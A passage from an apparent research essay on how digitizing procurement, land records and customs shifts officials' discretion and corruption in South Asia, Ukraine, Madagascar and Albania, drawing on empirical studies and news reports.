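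When only one firm reached the price stage, roads cost about 2 percent more per kilometer, and their final costs were higher relative to the agreed price by about 4 percentage points. This is not what we would expect if engineers were eliminating firms for good reasons, such as knowing which ones do poor work. These are correlations, and remote or difficult roads may both attract fewer qualified firms and cost more. Still, the pattern suggests that many engineers used the technical evaluation to choose the winner. They were not simply protecting local businesses, since local firms were slightly more likely to fail the evaluation. An earlier study by the same researchers found that state legislators, who have no official role in awarding these contracts, steered them to connected firms, so the engineer may be carrying out someone else's choice.

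After the award, a firm that won with a low price can ask for more money, or an inspector can accept work that nobody did. Lewis-Faupel and colleagues report that payments on completed Indian projects exceeded contract values by about 46 percent on average. This figure seems too high, because it compares payments that can cover several contracts with the average value of a single contract. Lehne and colleagues compared each road's final cost with its own agreement and found that it was 4 percent lower on average, though the difference varied widely between roads. There is clearer evidence of poor work, since 24 percent of the roads had failed their latest inspection. The earlier research on legislators also found that roads assigned to connected contractors were more likely to be listed as complete in official records but missing from the census.

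Blum and colleagues suspect that some corruption in Bangladesh moved to the period after contracts were signed, because officials there still managed signed contracts mainly on paper. Firms may have bid low and recovered the money later, in which case part of the larger discounts was not a real saving. The study cannot show whether this happened, because its data cover tenders only up to signature. The government was still introducing electronic contract management and payments when the World Bank (2023) reported on the system.

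Finally, firms can agree among themselves who will win, and an electronic auction will still accept their bids. In Ukraine, firms submit an opening bid and can lower it in later rounds. *Detection of Collusive Networks in Multistage Auctions*, by Baránek, Musolff and Titl, uses these rounds to look for cartels. If two firms open with almost the same price, their costs are probably similar, and each should expect to win by lowering its bid slightly. Two firms that compete with everyone else but repeatedly decline to undercut each other in this situation are probably cooperating. Pairs that the method flagged were about nine times as likely to have been punished by Ukraine's competition authority, though the margin of error is wide, from roughly four to fourteen times.

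In EconPol's *Online Public Procurement System Reduces Collusion in Ukraine*, the same researchers say they think the platform reduces collusion because it lets members of the public review purchases. They found little evidence of firms using the reviews to sabotage rivals. Firms can still rig an electronic auction, but the bidding records make them easier to catch. How much this matters depends on whether the competition authority acts on the records. In the OECD's *Competition and Corruption in Public Procurement* (2026), Ukraine's government still described procurement as particularly vulnerable to corruption and anticompetitive practices.

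### Auditors in Pakistan

A common response to these remaining gaps is to make more people approve each purchase. An experiment in Punjab, Pakistan, suggests that this can make things worse. Monitors there checked the paperwork for each purchase before the government paid. *The Allocation of Authority in Organizations* (Bandiera, Best and colleagues, 2020) describes a trial, run with the provincial government, that involved 600 purchasing officers in 26 districts. The trial shifted some of the monitors' authority to the officers and also tested performance pay.

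Giving officers more autonomy lowered prices by 9 percent, with no loss of quality. Prices should have risen if the officers had mainly been stealing and the monitors had been stopping them. The effect was stronger where the monitor tended to hold back approvals until the end of the fiscal year. Officers with more autonomy spent more time on purchasing, but this lowered prices only where monitors had been causing delays. Performance pay had little effect, except where the monitor did not delay approvals. This makes sense if officers can do little to lower prices, even for a bonus, when someone else decides how long suppliers wait to be paid.

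These monitors had the same kind of discretion as the ration dealer. They could approve a payment promptly or delay it for months, apparently without punishment. A supplier who expects to wait will probably charge more, so the cost appears in the purchasing officer's prices even though the monitor caused it. In an earlier version of the paper, Bandiera and colleagues describe monitors as a second set of agents with problems of their own. Whether to give authority to the officer or the monitor then depends on whose aims are closer to the public's.

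The Punjab experiment gave discretion back to front-line officials, and the government paid less as a result, so moving discretion does not always hurt the public. The result may not hold for road contracts elsewhere, because purchasing officers in Punjab may have been more honest than other officials, and a road contract is worth more to a firm than most office purchases. The way Indian engineers disqualified bidders is a reason not to give them the same freedom without checks.

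In VoxDev's *Autonomy*, Bandiera and colleagues recommend combining autonomy with rigorous audits after the purchase. Auditors could then still punish an officer for overpaying but could not hold up the payment. Electronic procurement could make such audits cheaper, because the bids and prices are already on record. It could also record how long each approval takes, so supervisors could see which monitors were causing delays. If a government instead adds a compulsory approval screen for the auditor, the auditor will keep the power to delay payment, which made purchases more expensive in Punjab.

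## Digitized land records: rollout studies, an experiment and fieldwork compared

Officials who keep land records have power over farmers similar to the power auditors in Punjab had over suppliers, whose payments they could delay. A landowner without an up-to-date record may be unable to sell a field or borrow against it. Several governments in South Asia have moved these records from village registers into central databases, and bribes for a copy of a record seem to have fallen a great deal. But officials still have to judge whether to change a record, and the evidence on bribes for changes is much less encouraging.

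### Why people pay to change a land record

A land record lists who owns each plot on a village map, and often who farms it. When somebody buys or inherits land, the record has to be updated, which South Asian officials call a mutation. Mattsson (2025), in *Information Systems, Service Delivery, and Corruption*, describes the process in Bangladesh. The new owner applies to the subdistrict land office, where staff check the papers and send them to a local office. An assistant there meets the applicant, looks at the land and recommends approval or rejection. The subdistrict office then compares the application with the existing record, and its head, usually a junior civil servant, meets the applicant and approves the change. The official fee is 1,150 taka, about 14 dollars.

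Applicants told Mattsson's interviewers what bribe a person like them would normally pay, and their answers averaged 6,718 taka, almost six times the fee. They were willing to pay only 2,189 taka for the fastest realistic service, so the bribes probably bought approval as well as speed. Each plot belongs to one subdistrict, so an owner asked for a large bribe cannot try another office. Going without the record is also risky. The applicants' land was worth an average of 1.9 million taka, and land disputes lie behind more than 60 percent of court cases in Bangladesh, according to the Behavioural Insights Team (2020).

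Copying a land record takes much less judgment than changing one. There is only one correct copy, and anyone with access to the database can print it. To record a change of ownership (a mutation), someone has to decide whether a sale was genuine, or whether a dead owner had a second daughter. So we expect a database to remove discretion over copies, but to leave discretion over changes with the same officials or move it to someone else.

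### Bhoomi in Karnataka

In the Indian state of Karnataka, 9,000 village accountants used to keep the land records on paper. Bhoomi, which the state launched in 2000, put 20 million records belonging to 6.7 million farmers into a database. Chawla, the official who designed the system, presents it in *Bhoomi* as a way to take discretion away from civil servants "at operating levels". The Associated Press (2012) reported that farmers who used to wait for days and bribe the village accountant could get an instant printout for 10 rupees at any of 200 government kiosks. Requests to change a record joined a first-come, first-served queue, which made it harder for an official to hold one back until the applicant paid.

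Early surveys of users reported a steep fall in bribes at the kiosks. The fall is believable for copies, because a farmer who has just paid 10 rupees knows whether anyone asked for more, and a clerk can't easily demand a bribe for a printout that takes a minute. However, interviews with kiosk users miss people who gave up or never came, and provide little evidence of what an owner later pays in the offices that approve a mutation.

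Solomon Benjamin and colleagues (2007) instead did fieldwork on land dealings, and found that bribery had moved to higher offices and that larger buyers had gained. Raman and Benjamin (2013), in *Property and politics in globalising Bangalore*, similarly argue that people use programs for digitizing titles to reshape power over land inside and outside the government. *The Rhetoric and Reality of Transparency*, which builds on the 2007 fieldwork, warns that opening land information to everyone may make it harder for weaker groups to protect their claims. This may be partly because a developer with a lawyer can search a central database for plots with weak paperwork, while a farmer who used to argue with the village accountant has to travel to town. Raman and Bawa (2012), in *Interacting with the state via ICTs*, add that Karnataka's later service kiosks often complicated people's dealings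 with the government.

Fieldwork like this can trace a payment to an office that no kiosk survey would cover, but it cannot show how common such payments are across a state. It also cannot easily separate the effect of the database from that of a land boom, since large buyers around Bangalore would probably have done well under paper records too.

The surveys and the fieldwork can both be right, since the kiosks mainly changed how people get copies of land records, while the fieldworkers looked at land transfers. Later evidence suggests that officials in other offices still had opportunities to take bribes. India's national auditor, the CAG, describes three separate bodies that administer land in Karnataka, responsible for surveys, deed registration and revenue. It found that the surveyors' software wasn't linked to a digitized register of plots, so staff had to intervene manually and applicants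 waited longer for sketches of their land. Surveyors who can delay a sketch could charge applicants for faster service, even if kiosk clerks no longer can.

Karnataka has since automated much of the work. Sukumaran (2025), in *The Ground Reality*, reports that 67 percent of the year's updates to land records happened without manual intervention. This must have removed many small opportunities for bribes, but the remaining third probably includes the disputed cases, where an official's decision is worth the most.

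*Going Digital* (Deininger and Goyal 2012), the nearest rollout study, compared 387 registration offices in the neighboring state of Andhra Pradesh that computerized at different times between 1999 and 2005. Lending rose modestly in urban areas but not in rural ones. Credit data cannot show whether anyone paid a bribe or lost a field, so the result does not settle the argument over Bhoomi, but it suggests a limit to what faster access can achieve. Deininger and Goyal point out that computerization left the quality of the underlying information unchanged, so a bank that gets a copy of a record quickly still cannot be sure it is accurate.

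### Punjab moves the work to new staff

In Punjab, Pakistan, about 8,000 village officers called patwaris kept the paper records of 20 million landowners, sometimes in cloth bags. Between 2011 and 2015 the province opened 150 service centers, one in each subdistrict, and recruited staff from outside to run them. Owners can get a certified copy of their land record within minutes by giving a national ID number, and can register a sale or inheritance at the same center. The average time for a transaction fell from two months to 45 minutes.

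Beg (2021), in *Digitization and Development*, used five rounds of household surveys between 2005 and 2016 to compare districts as their centers opened. The government did not open the centers in random order, but Beg found no sign that the early districts were already changing differently from the others. Once every subdistrict in a district had a center, the share of landowning households that rented out land rose by 6 percentage points, from 22 percent. Landowning households were also 12 percent more likely to leave farming, and some started businesses. An owner who fears that someone will claim his land while he is away has a reason to keep farming it himself, even if he would earn more in town.

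Households that went on farming rented more land, and the average farm grew by about an acre, or 15 percent. Farms run by the most productive quarter of farmers grew the most, by 24 percent. Yields on individual farms did not clearly change, but satellite images showed more vegetation, and district-wide cereal yields rose by about 5 percent, a borderline result. The centers had no measurable effect on land sales. The surveys did not record migration, so Beg checked instead whether more households received money from relatives elsewhere, and found no clear change.

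The poorest landowners responded most, the opposite of what the fieldwork on Bhoomi would suggest. But the two findings concern different markets, since Beg measured renting between farmers across a province, while the fieldworkers in Karnataka looked at competition for land around a booming city. Beg's surveys also cannot show who could alter the database. Patwaris kept some influence, because they still reported changes of tenant to the centers at the start of each season.

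*Spillovers in State Capacity Building* (Aman-Rana and Minaudier, 2026) has better evidence on bribes. In a survey before the reform, 65 percent of households said they could not get land record services without unofficial payments. In 2016, only 2 percent reported paying a bribe for a digitized record. The surveys asked different questions, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. Local officials reported a smaller change, perhaps partly because some villages in their areas still used paper. The share who agreed that people tipped, or wanted to tip, for a land title fell from 48 to 33 percent.

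The officials who lost control of land records also assessed and collected a tax on farming. Aman-Rana and Minaudier found that tax collection fell by 47 percent in the districts that digitized first, compared with districts still on paper. Satellite images and household surveys showed no significant fall in cultivated land or farmers' profits, but officials reported less cultivated land in their assessments and so demanded less tax. They also collected a much smaller share of what they demanded.

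One explanation is that officials had been using land records as leverage. Under the paper system, an official could offer to process a farmer's title if he paid his tax. Nearly half of the 118 officials surveyed thought digitization had made tax collection worse, and 64 percent of those blamed their loss of influence over taxpayers. Officials may also have made up for lost bribes by recording less land than a farmer had planted and taking a share of the tax he saved. This would be corruption with theft in Shleifer and Vishny's sense, and the farmer would have no reason to report it. The results are consistent with both explanations. If the second is right, the reform reduced officials' discretion over land records, and they made more use of their discretion over tax assessments. The study tracks the effect for only about two years, because by 2014 the last districts had begun to digitize,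 leaving no others in the province for comparison.

### Faster mutations in Bangladesh, but no smaller bribes

Bangladesh left mutations with the same officials and, from February 2017, gradually moved the applications online. Mattsson tested whether data from the new system could be used to make these officials work faster and take fewer bribes. The experiment covered 311 land offices, 60 percent of the country's total. The heads of a randomly chosen half and their supervisors received a monthly scorecard for up to 16 months. The scorecard showed how many applications the office had processed within the government's limit of 45 working days and how many were overdue. It also ranked the office against the others and displayed a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Offices in both groups had the online system, so the trial measured the effect of the scorecards and provides little evidence about the effect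 of going online.

The scorecards raised the share of applications processed within the time limit by 6 percentage points, from 56 percent, and cut processing times by about 12 percent. Almost all of the improvement came from offices that had been slower than most. Supervisors seem to have paid attention to the scorecards, because heads of slow offices who received them were 17 percentage points less likely to be promoted during the experiment than those who received none.

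Bribes did not fall, however. Mattsson's team interviewed 2,869 applicants at 112 of the offices, and the typical bribe was about 15 percent higher where officials received scorecards. The difference could be due to chance, but the data rule out a fall of more than 4 percent. In offices that were already fast, bribes rose by 38 percent although the service got no faster. In the slow offices that sped up, bribes did not clearly change, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out a fall of up to 29 percent.

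Mattsson suggests that officials limit the bribes they take to protect their reputations. In his account, a good scorecard improves the reputation of an official who was already quick, so he can demand more in bribes. The explanation fits the pattern, but Mattsson settled on it after the results had contradicted the model he registered in advance, and the difference between fast and slow offices is only borderline significant.

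The scorecards measured delay, but officials also controlled approval, so an official who could no longer hold up an application could still reject it. Mattsson found some signs that the fast offices wrongly rejected more applications after receiving scorecards, possibly because applicants refused to pay the higher bribes.

The time saved was worth about 9.7 million dollars a year, judging by what applicants said they would pay for faster service. Bribes rose by an estimated 6.6 million dollars. The online system recorded the time savings, but the researchers learned about the bribes only by interviewing applicants.

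### Telangana moves the power by law

Telangana, a state in southern India, abolished the posts of its village record keepers, the village revenue officers. According to LatestLaws, the chief minister, K. Chandrasekhar Rao, had accused the officers of corruption after a series of complaints. The Telangana Legislature's *Abolition of the Posts of Village Revenue Officers Act* (2020), which received the governor's assent on September 19, moved them to equivalent jobs in other government departments unless they chose to retire or resign. A companion law, the *Telangana Rights in Land and Pattadar Pass Books Act* (2020), came into force on October 29, the day the state's new land portal, Dharani, began operating.

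Someone still had to correct mistakes in the records. Dharani moved this power from local officials mainly to district collectors, who run whole districts, and to whoever could change the portal itself. The News Minute's *How is Bhu Bharati, Telangana's new land records system, different from Dharani* reports that people could not appeal to local revenue officials, and that the government had never issued clear rules for applying the law. A farmer whose plot appeared under the wrong name could no longer settle the matter in his village, honestly or with a bribe.

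It is harder to establish how people used that power. In December 2024, the Congress government that replaced Rao's ordered a forensic audit of Dharani's transactions. In NewsMeter's *Systemic irregularities in Dharani portal* (2026), the revenue minister blamed flaws built into the system and announced a review of its code. Officials told Hyderabad Mail that the portal locked small user charges but left the much larger sums for stamp duty and registration editable. Deccan Chronicle's *Dharani Probes Pile Up, but No Action Yet* reported that the audit had found more than 10,000 suspicious transactions, but that no official, politician or agency had faced consequences.

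The accusations come from political rivals, and the audit began in two areas that Deccan Chronicle's *22 Lakh Acres Gone Missing Under BRS Regime* describes as strongholds of leaders of Rao's party. A transaction can also look suspicious because of an error carried over from older records. Even so, anyone with inside access to the portal who could edit payments or reclassify land could affect far more people than a village officer could. Fieldworkers have found something similar with the employment scheme's software.

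The *Telangana Bhu Bharati (Record of Rights in Land) Act* (2025) repealed the Dharani law. It received the governor's assent on January 3 and came into force on April 14, together with a new portal, Bhu Bharati. The act restores appeals within the district.

| Official who decides a correction | First appeal | Second appeal |
|---|---|---|
| Tahsildar, who heads a subdistrict | Revenue divisional officer | District collector |
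| Revenue divisional officer | District collector | Land tribunal |
| District collector | Land tribunal | None in the act |

Senior officials still control the most valuable cases. According to Deccan Chronicle, divisional officers handle corrections to records of land worth less than 500,000 rupees, while collectors handle more valuable land and complex changes, such as taking a plot off the list of land that nobody may sell. Under the act, the state's land commissioner serves as the tribunal until the government sets one up, so an appeal against a collector may go to another senior official in the same administration.

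The new portal has already attracted similar complaints. In January 2026 the revenue minister dismissed claims of huge fraud in its registrations as false, according to The Siasat Daily's *Forensic audit of Dharani to be held in all Telangana districts*. But in July the cabinet ordered an inquiry into both portals, according to Telangana Today's *State Cabinet orders SET probe into Dharani and Bhu Bharathi portals* (2026). The newspaper has also described complaints that valuable plots passed to other people overnight and that someone deliberately listed legitimate private land as prohibited. These are still allegations, but a government has less reason to exaggerate faults in its own portal than in its rival's.

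### What happens to a wrong entry

Bhu Bharati started with Dharani's data. The 2025 act keeps that electronic record in force until the government prepares a new one, and presumes every entry correct until someone proves otherwise or an official amends it. When land is sold, the registrar must follow the electronic entry. A village officer's decades-old mistake that a clerk later typed into the database therefore has the same legal force as an accurate entry.

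Suppose a man leaves a field to his son and daughter, but the record names only the son. Under the paper system, the sale might have taken months. Officials profited from such delays, but the delays also gave people like the daughter time to object. A cautious buyer would also have asked around the village, where people knew about her. With a database, the son can quickly get a certified copy of the record and sell to a stranger who sees no need to ask. The daughter can apply for a correction, appeal, or sue her brother to establish her right, but the act bars her from suing the government over the entry.

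In inheritance cases, the Telangana act prevents such delays by treating the record as amended if the tahsildar makes no decision within a set period. This takes away his power to charge for speed, but it also lets a false claim succeed because nobody looked at it. He must notify affected people already named in the record and anyone else he has reason to believe has an interest. A daughter who is missing from the record will hear of the claim only if she sees the published notice or he knows she exists, and there is no longer a village officer who might tell him about her.

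When Karnataka moved its land records into Bhoomi, it declared the old paper documents invalid, according to the Associated Press. Many were tattered, and some were probably forged. But if a clerk had copied a name or an area wrongly into the new system, the owner may have lost the best proof of the mistake.

A database can also make it harder to leave someone out. The International Growth Centre's *Strengthening women's property rights in Pakistan brings opportunities* reports that digitized records in Pakistan raised daughters' chances of inheriting farmland by more than 50 percent. National ID numbers may have helped, since they make it easier to check who belongs to a family. However, daughters who inherited also tended to marry earlier and attend school less, and they were less likely to have an ID card. Some families may have kept daughters from getting cards so that the daughters would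 be harder to find, which would mean those families had gained control over who appeared in the system.

To correct old errors, someone has to visit the land and talk to the people who claim it. The 2025 act lets the government resurvey a village and write a new record from the results. This could fix many mistakes that software only copies, but surveyors and revenue officers would have to decide where each boundary runs and whose claim to believe.

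## Forensic data, prosecutions and fieldwork on the people who run the systems

Surveys of citizens are a poor way to find out what system operators do. A farmer in Telangana can say whether the village revenue officer asked him for a bribe, but he has probably never met anyone who could change his plot in the state's database. Better evidence comes from the records operators leave behind, from criminal investigations and from researchers who spend months with officials. At Madagascar's main port, people who controlled the customs software seem to have sold that control to importers' agents. In Albania, prosecutors suspect the heads of the agency that built an AI "minister" of rigging tenders, but no court has decided the case. In Andhra Pradesh, senior officials used software to take discretion away from village staff, but the staff kept some of it.

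### Random inspectors at a port in Madagascar

Madagascar collects 48 percent of its tax revenue at customs, most of it in the port of Toamasina. An importer there hires a licensed broker, who declares what the cargo is and what it is worth. A customs inspector checks the declaration, raises the value if it looks too low, and works out the tax. If she accepts a false value, the importer can save thousands of dollars. Each of the port's roughly 16 inspectors oversees the collection of about 17 million dollars a year. They earn 21 times the country's average income and get a share of the fines they impose, but only 6 percent of inspectors in a national survey thought customs punished unethical conduct.

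A broker who plans to understate the value of goods needs to know beforehand that the inspector will accept it. To prevent such deals, software assigns the inspector. More than 100 countries use the same customs software, which assigns inspectors at random by default. Under the official rule in Toamasina, a new declaration goes to whichever inspector on duty has the fewest waiting. Faster inspectors get more work, but no broker should get the same inspector unusually often. In *Corruption in Customs*, Chalendard, Fernandes and colleagues (2023) tested whether assignments there followed the rule.

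Suppose an inspector handles 10 percent of the port's declarations in a half-year, and one broker files 100. She should get about 10 of them. By chance she might get 14 or 15, but she would get 20 or more only about twice in a thousand times. If she gets 35, somebody has probably steered them to her. With 16 inspectors and 46 brokers there are more than 700 pairs, so some will meet unusually often by chance. The researchers therefore simulated the assignments thousands of times and flagged only the pairs that met far more often than the simulations could explain. They also ran the test on two kinds of cargo where nobody has much reason to pay a bribe. It flagged none of the cargo that owed no tax and 1 percent of the cargo that inspectors do not check.

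The method flagged 10 percent of declarations for ordinary taxable cargo. Some of these are innocent, since about 10 of the 35 in the example would have reached the inspector anyway. The method also misses any deal between a broker and an inspector who met by chance.

Nobody observed a bribe, and an unusual pairing is not proof of corruption, but the contents of these declarations make corruption the likeliest explanation. The declarations were subject to higher taxes than others and listed lower prices for similar goods, so inspectors should have checked them more closely. But the more a pair exceeded its expected share, the faster the inspector cleared the broker's goods and the less often she recorded fraud. These comparisons account for some inspectors being quicker or more careless with everybody. Chalendard and colleagues also found that heavy workloads, night shifts and familiarity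 between inspector and broker could not explain the pattern.

By a rough estimate, the flagged declarations would have brought in 26 percent more tax without the scheme, and the port's total revenue would have been about 3 percent higher. In a typical half-year, two inspectors accounted for 55 percent of the losses. Yet the inspectors most involved in the scheme tended to look like good performers because they got the most valuable cargo. An inspector who collects 12,000 of the 16,000 dollars due on a valuable shipment will look better than an honest colleague who collects the full 9,000 due on an ordinary one. A manager who ranked staff by tax collected per declaration might therefore have promoted an inspector involved in the scheme.

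### Who chose the inspectors

The software's initial assignments were far from random, so most of the manipulation must have happened inside the system. The port manager could also overrule the software, for example when an inspector was ill. He did this for 6 percent of declarations, which made the unusual pairings more common. When the researchers showed him their analysis, he acknowledged that manipulation was widespread.

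An outside auditor of the IT system noticed that someone was using the administrator account, which can override basic settings, several times a day instead of the usual few times a year. The auditor also saw long queues outside the office of the head of the IT department, who would not normally deal with the public. Aghion and Tirole suggested finding out whose favor people seek, and here people seem to have sought the IT department's.

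The study has no data from before the software, so it cannot show that computers made customs more corrupt. Inspectors may have been just as corrupt when a supervisor assigned the files. But nobody was supposed to choose the inspector under the new system, and the people who ran it could make that choice for years without being caught. By the definition used here, they had discretion that the official rules gave to no one.

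The head of customs suspended the head of the IT department, and customs punished several inspectors or pressed them to retire. In November 2017 he also gave the job of assigning declarations to inspectors to GasyNet, an outside company that already helped customs assess which cargo was risky. Unusual pairings of brokers and inspectors almost disappeared. They came back about four months later, because customs IT staff had found a way to keep some declarations from reaching GasyNet. Those declarations went disproportionately to inspectors who had been paired too often with the same brokers before. Theory predicts this kind of persistence when both sides gain from a corrupt deal.

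| | Customs software assigned inspectors (January 2015 to November 2017) | GasyNet assigned inspectors (November 2017 to November 2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Main sign of manipulation | 10% of declarations in unusual pairings | 7.2% of declarations withheld from GasyNet |
| Extra tax the average suspect declaration would have paid | About 3,000 dollars (26%) | About 11,200 dollars (130%) |
| Extra revenue for the port without the scheme | 3% | 2.6% |

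Only about a third of the withheld declarations were in unusual pairings, and others may have bypassed GasyNet by accident. The suspect declarations in the last two rows of the second column are those that were both withheld and in unusual pairings. They made up less than 3 percent of all declarations, compared with 10 percent before, but each one cost the treasury much more, so total losses hardly changed. These figures depend on estimates of the goods' true value. The change of assignment was also not an experiment, and inspectors went on strike that year.

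The reform did make the scheme easier to find. GasyNet could compare its own list of declarations with the list of cargo that had cleared customs, and any cargo missing from GasyNet's list had bypassed it. This exposed the withholding after roughly eight months, and customs eventually stopped it with better IT infrastructure. The comparison was possible because an organization outside the IT department kept a separate record. Other governments could keep separate records for land or ration databases at little cost, but someone would have to compare them and be willing to act on the results.

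GasyNet has also gained power. It chose the inspectors, and it scores the risk of each shipment with its own unpublished model. The declarations it assigned showed hardly any unusual pairings, which is good evidence that it did not rig the assignments. The study did not test whether anyone influenced the risk scores. An inspector can disregard a score, but a low one would give her an excuse not to open a container.

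### Albania's AI minister and the agency that built it

In September 2025 Albania's prime minister, Edi Rama, appointed an AI system called Diella as minister for public procurement. It was to assess every bid independently, and Rama promised that tenders would be "100% free of corruption", according to Akin's *Albania Appoints First AI-Created Government Minister* (2025). In December, prosecutors placed the director and deputy director of the National Agency for the Information Society, which had built Diella, under house arrest on suspicion of rigging the agency's own tenders.

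Diella does much less than its ministerial title suggests. It began in January 2025 as a chatbot to help people use the government's online services. The agency built it with technology from Microsoft and OpenAI, as Pérez (2026) reports in *Ministra albanesa creada con IA para combatir la corrupción*. In August 2026, IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reported that the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders, and that Rama said it would do so eventually. As far as is known, no official has lost any discretion to Diella, so Albania's experience cannot yet show whether an AI system would award contracts honestly.

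In the criminal case, prosecutors allege that the agency's leaders steered contracts to a criminal group and took kickbacks, including cash hidden in wine boxes, according to IntelliNews. They also suspect that members of the group kidnapped a technology entrepreneur to make him withdraw his appeals against more than a dozen of the agency's tenders. Authorities have ordered the seizure of property, vehicles and money worth more than 40 million euros. Politiko's *A criminal group at the head of the AKSHI* reports that prosecutors accuse two men from outside the agency of creating the group. Police arrested one of them, a businessman, in August 2026, according to Tirana Times' *Arrest Exposes Albania’s Crime-Politics Nexus* (2026).

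Prosecutors had not indicted anyone over these allegations as of August 2026, though the agency's director and deputy director faced charges of breaking procurement rules and cooperating with a criminal organization. By then a court had replaced the director's house arrest with a duty to report to prosecutors, according to Gazeta Telegraf's *Abuzimi me tenderat e AKSHI-t, Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK*. She had left the agency and was still under investigation on October 12, when Gazeta Shqip's *Ish-drejtoresha e AKSHI-t, Mirlinda Karçanaj paraqitet në SPAK* reported that she had appeared at the prosecutors' office. The contract to develop Diella is not among the suspect tenders. Tirana Times has noted that companies with contracts from the agency made unusually high profits, which would fit the allegations, but software companies can also have high margins for honest reasons.

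The story on some websites that Diella itself took a bribe is evidently satire published as news. bb.lv's *Albania's Virtual Minister of Artificial Intelligence Suspected of Bribery* (2025) gave the sum as 1.3 million euros and quoted a lawyer who argued that his client had no body and so could not spend the money on watches.

Prosecutors suspect that officials wrote tender criteria to favor particular companies, according to Gazeta Shqip. If so, the officials used their discretion before any bid arrived, as in Bangladesh and India. An AI evaluator that scores bids would not remove this discretion, because it would apply the officials' criteria and choose the favored company.

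Diella could also give the agency much more discretion. The agency runs the government's digital infrastructure, including Diella, according to Koha's *Shqipëria krijoi Diellën për ta luftuar korrupsionin*, and the journalist Anliker reports that it answers directly to the prime minister. A corrupt purchasing officer can influence only his own office's tenders, but if Diella evaluated bids for the whole government, anyone who could change its instructions or the documents it reads could influence every tender. The agency also buys a lot of technology, so some of the bidders might be its own suppliers.

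Albania is a middle-income country that hopes to join the European Union by 2030, and it has much more money and technical skill than Madagascar. Problems with system operators there would suggest that a lack of staff or computers is not the only cause. Albania also has a special anti-corruption prosecution office that has arrested a former president and the mayor of the capital. Few poorer countries have anyone able and willing to investigate the people who run the government's servers, so if such cases rarely reach the courts elsewhere, as with Telangana's Dharani portal, that is only weak evidence that system operators are honest.

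In a separate case, the same office announced in October 2025 that it had indicted Belinda Balluku, then deputy prime minister, over tenders for a road tunnel worth 190 million euros, according to International IDEA's *SPAK indicts Deputy PM Balluku over alleged tender equality violations* (2025). By November 2026 she was facing trial for corruption and money laundering, according to Tirana Times' *Former Deputy PM Balluku Faces Corruption and Money Laundering Trial* (2026). No court has convicted her. But if the most valuable tenders in Albania are corrupt, the pressure probably comes from ministers, and software overseen by the head of the government will do little to stop it.

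### Software updates as a way to control village staff

Andhra Pradesh offers a more hopeful example of moving discretion upward. From 2006, the state used a central database to manage the employment scheme whose wages it later paid through Smartcards. Rajesh Veeraraghavan, a former Microsoft software developer, did fieldwork with the scheme's officials, auditors and workers for his book *Patching Development*. He compares how senior officials governed the scheme to patching software, because they made a small change, saw how local staff got around it, and then made another. The book's chapter on technology, *Patching Technologies of Control* (2022), examines how these changes affected the discretion of lower officials.

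In Rajagopalan's interview *Rajesh Veeraraghavan on Information Politics and Social Change*, Veeraraghavan says he was surprised by how detailed senior officials' controls on local staff were. Senior officials decided which columns of a form local staff could read but not edit. They fixed the list of projects so that work went to public land or to the land of Dalits, who are at the bottom of the caste order, and local staff could not move it to richer farmers' fields. They also required location data to prove that staff had visited a worksite, so some staff sent their phones to the site without going themselves.

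In *The Politics of Openness*, a 2015 talk at Harvard, Veeraraghavan concludes that the system reduced corruption "but only up to a point", because local politicians and officials kept some of their power to take money. He does not estimate how much corruption fell, but the Smartcards results are consistent with his conclusion.

The discretion that village staff lost went mainly to senior officials in the state capital. Veeraraghavan told Rajagopalan that it was "hoarded at that level". These officials put village records online but showed Veeraraghavan few of their own documents. They justified their control by arguing that power given to the villages would go to local landowners and contractors. They may well have been right, and the Dalits and members of tribal communities who made up about half of the scheme's workers had the most to lose. The officials' discretion probably did some good,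 at least while they wanted the money to reach workers.

In Andhra Pradesh, the effect of computerizing a welfare program depended on politics. For *MGNREGA, Power Politics, and Computerization in Andhra Pradesh*, Masiero and Maiorano (2017) interviewed 68 people, from senior officials and programmers to workers. They report that the chief minister who launched the system wanted a reputation for clean welfare programs and used the system to keep state legislators away from the money, though he tolerated widespread corruption elsewhere. After he died, the same software stayed in use, but his successors had less control over the legislators, who pushed for more spending on materials because their contractors could profit from it.

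Central control also made some mistakes harder to correct. Veeraraghavan tried to help a worker who could not get benefits because of a problem with an Aadhaar number. The local office sent him to the bank, where the staff did not understand the error and said it had to go to the district. Nobody seemed to be acting in bad faith. Veeraraghavan, who has written code and understands databases, could not get it fixed, and an illiterate laborer would have had even less chance. Under the older system, the laborer might at least have bribed somebody who could help.

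### Records that workers can check

Most of the checking in this system was done from above, but Andhra Pradesh also let workers check the records. Every six months, auditors took the official records door to door in each village and asked people what work they had done and what they had been paid. They then read out any differences between the records and the answers at a public meeting. Digital records made this easier, whereas activists in Bihar had to copy paper registers by hand first.

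In *An important new book on technology, power and development*, Green (2022) quotes Veeraraghavan's account of one such hearing, which a laborers' union organized. According to the records, a man called Kanchi had worked for forty days and received 4,000 rupees. He told the meeting that he had received only 1,000. The head of the village council, whom Kanchi accused of taking the rest, grabbed the microphone and hit the organizer with its stand. Posting the same figures on a website would have achieved little on its own, because many of the workers could not read it.

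Audits may also shift theft to places where workers do not notice it. In *Social Audits and MGNREGA Delivery*, Afridi and Iversen (2022) tracked audit results in Andhra Pradesh over time. The amount stolen per wage irregularity fell modestly, but materials irregularities increased. A worker knows how many days she worked but not how much cement went into a culvert, and she loses no wages if someone overcharges for it. Some of the increase may have come from auditors getting better at examining invoices. But legislators' contractors make their money on materials, so theft probably did move from village staff toward people with better connections.

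### Contractors, paying agents and people who correct errors

Governments with few programmers usually hire outsiders to build and run their systems. In most Indian states a government agency builds the software for welfare programs, but Andhra Pradesh hired Tata Consultancy Services, a large private company. A senior official told Masiero and Maiorano that the company's experience guaranteed a reliable system. They found no evidence that the company misused its position. Still, senior officials who wanted to make a column read-only presumably had to ask its programmers, and few people in the government could have checked whether the programmers had made other changes.

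The company's system also depended on attendance sheets that Field Assistants still filled in. Masiero and Maiorano argue that the system reinforced the Field Assistants' authority, because what they reported became the official record. That may be true of the record, but Smartcards took away some of the Field Assistants' control over the cash. Masiero and Maiorano also interviewed workers in only one district, where volunteer groups were helping people with complaints, so they may have heard more about failures than they would have from a random sample.

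Politicians wanted to decide who got these jobs. A senior official said that "all field assistant posts are political posts". In 2012 the government had the software rank former workers by seniority, literacy and days worked, and pick three candidates for each vacancy. The government told local officials to appoint one of the three. In some places officials sent the three names to the local legislator for approval, and in others they appointed somebody not on the list. The rule made patronage harder, but legislators who could get around it kept their discretion.

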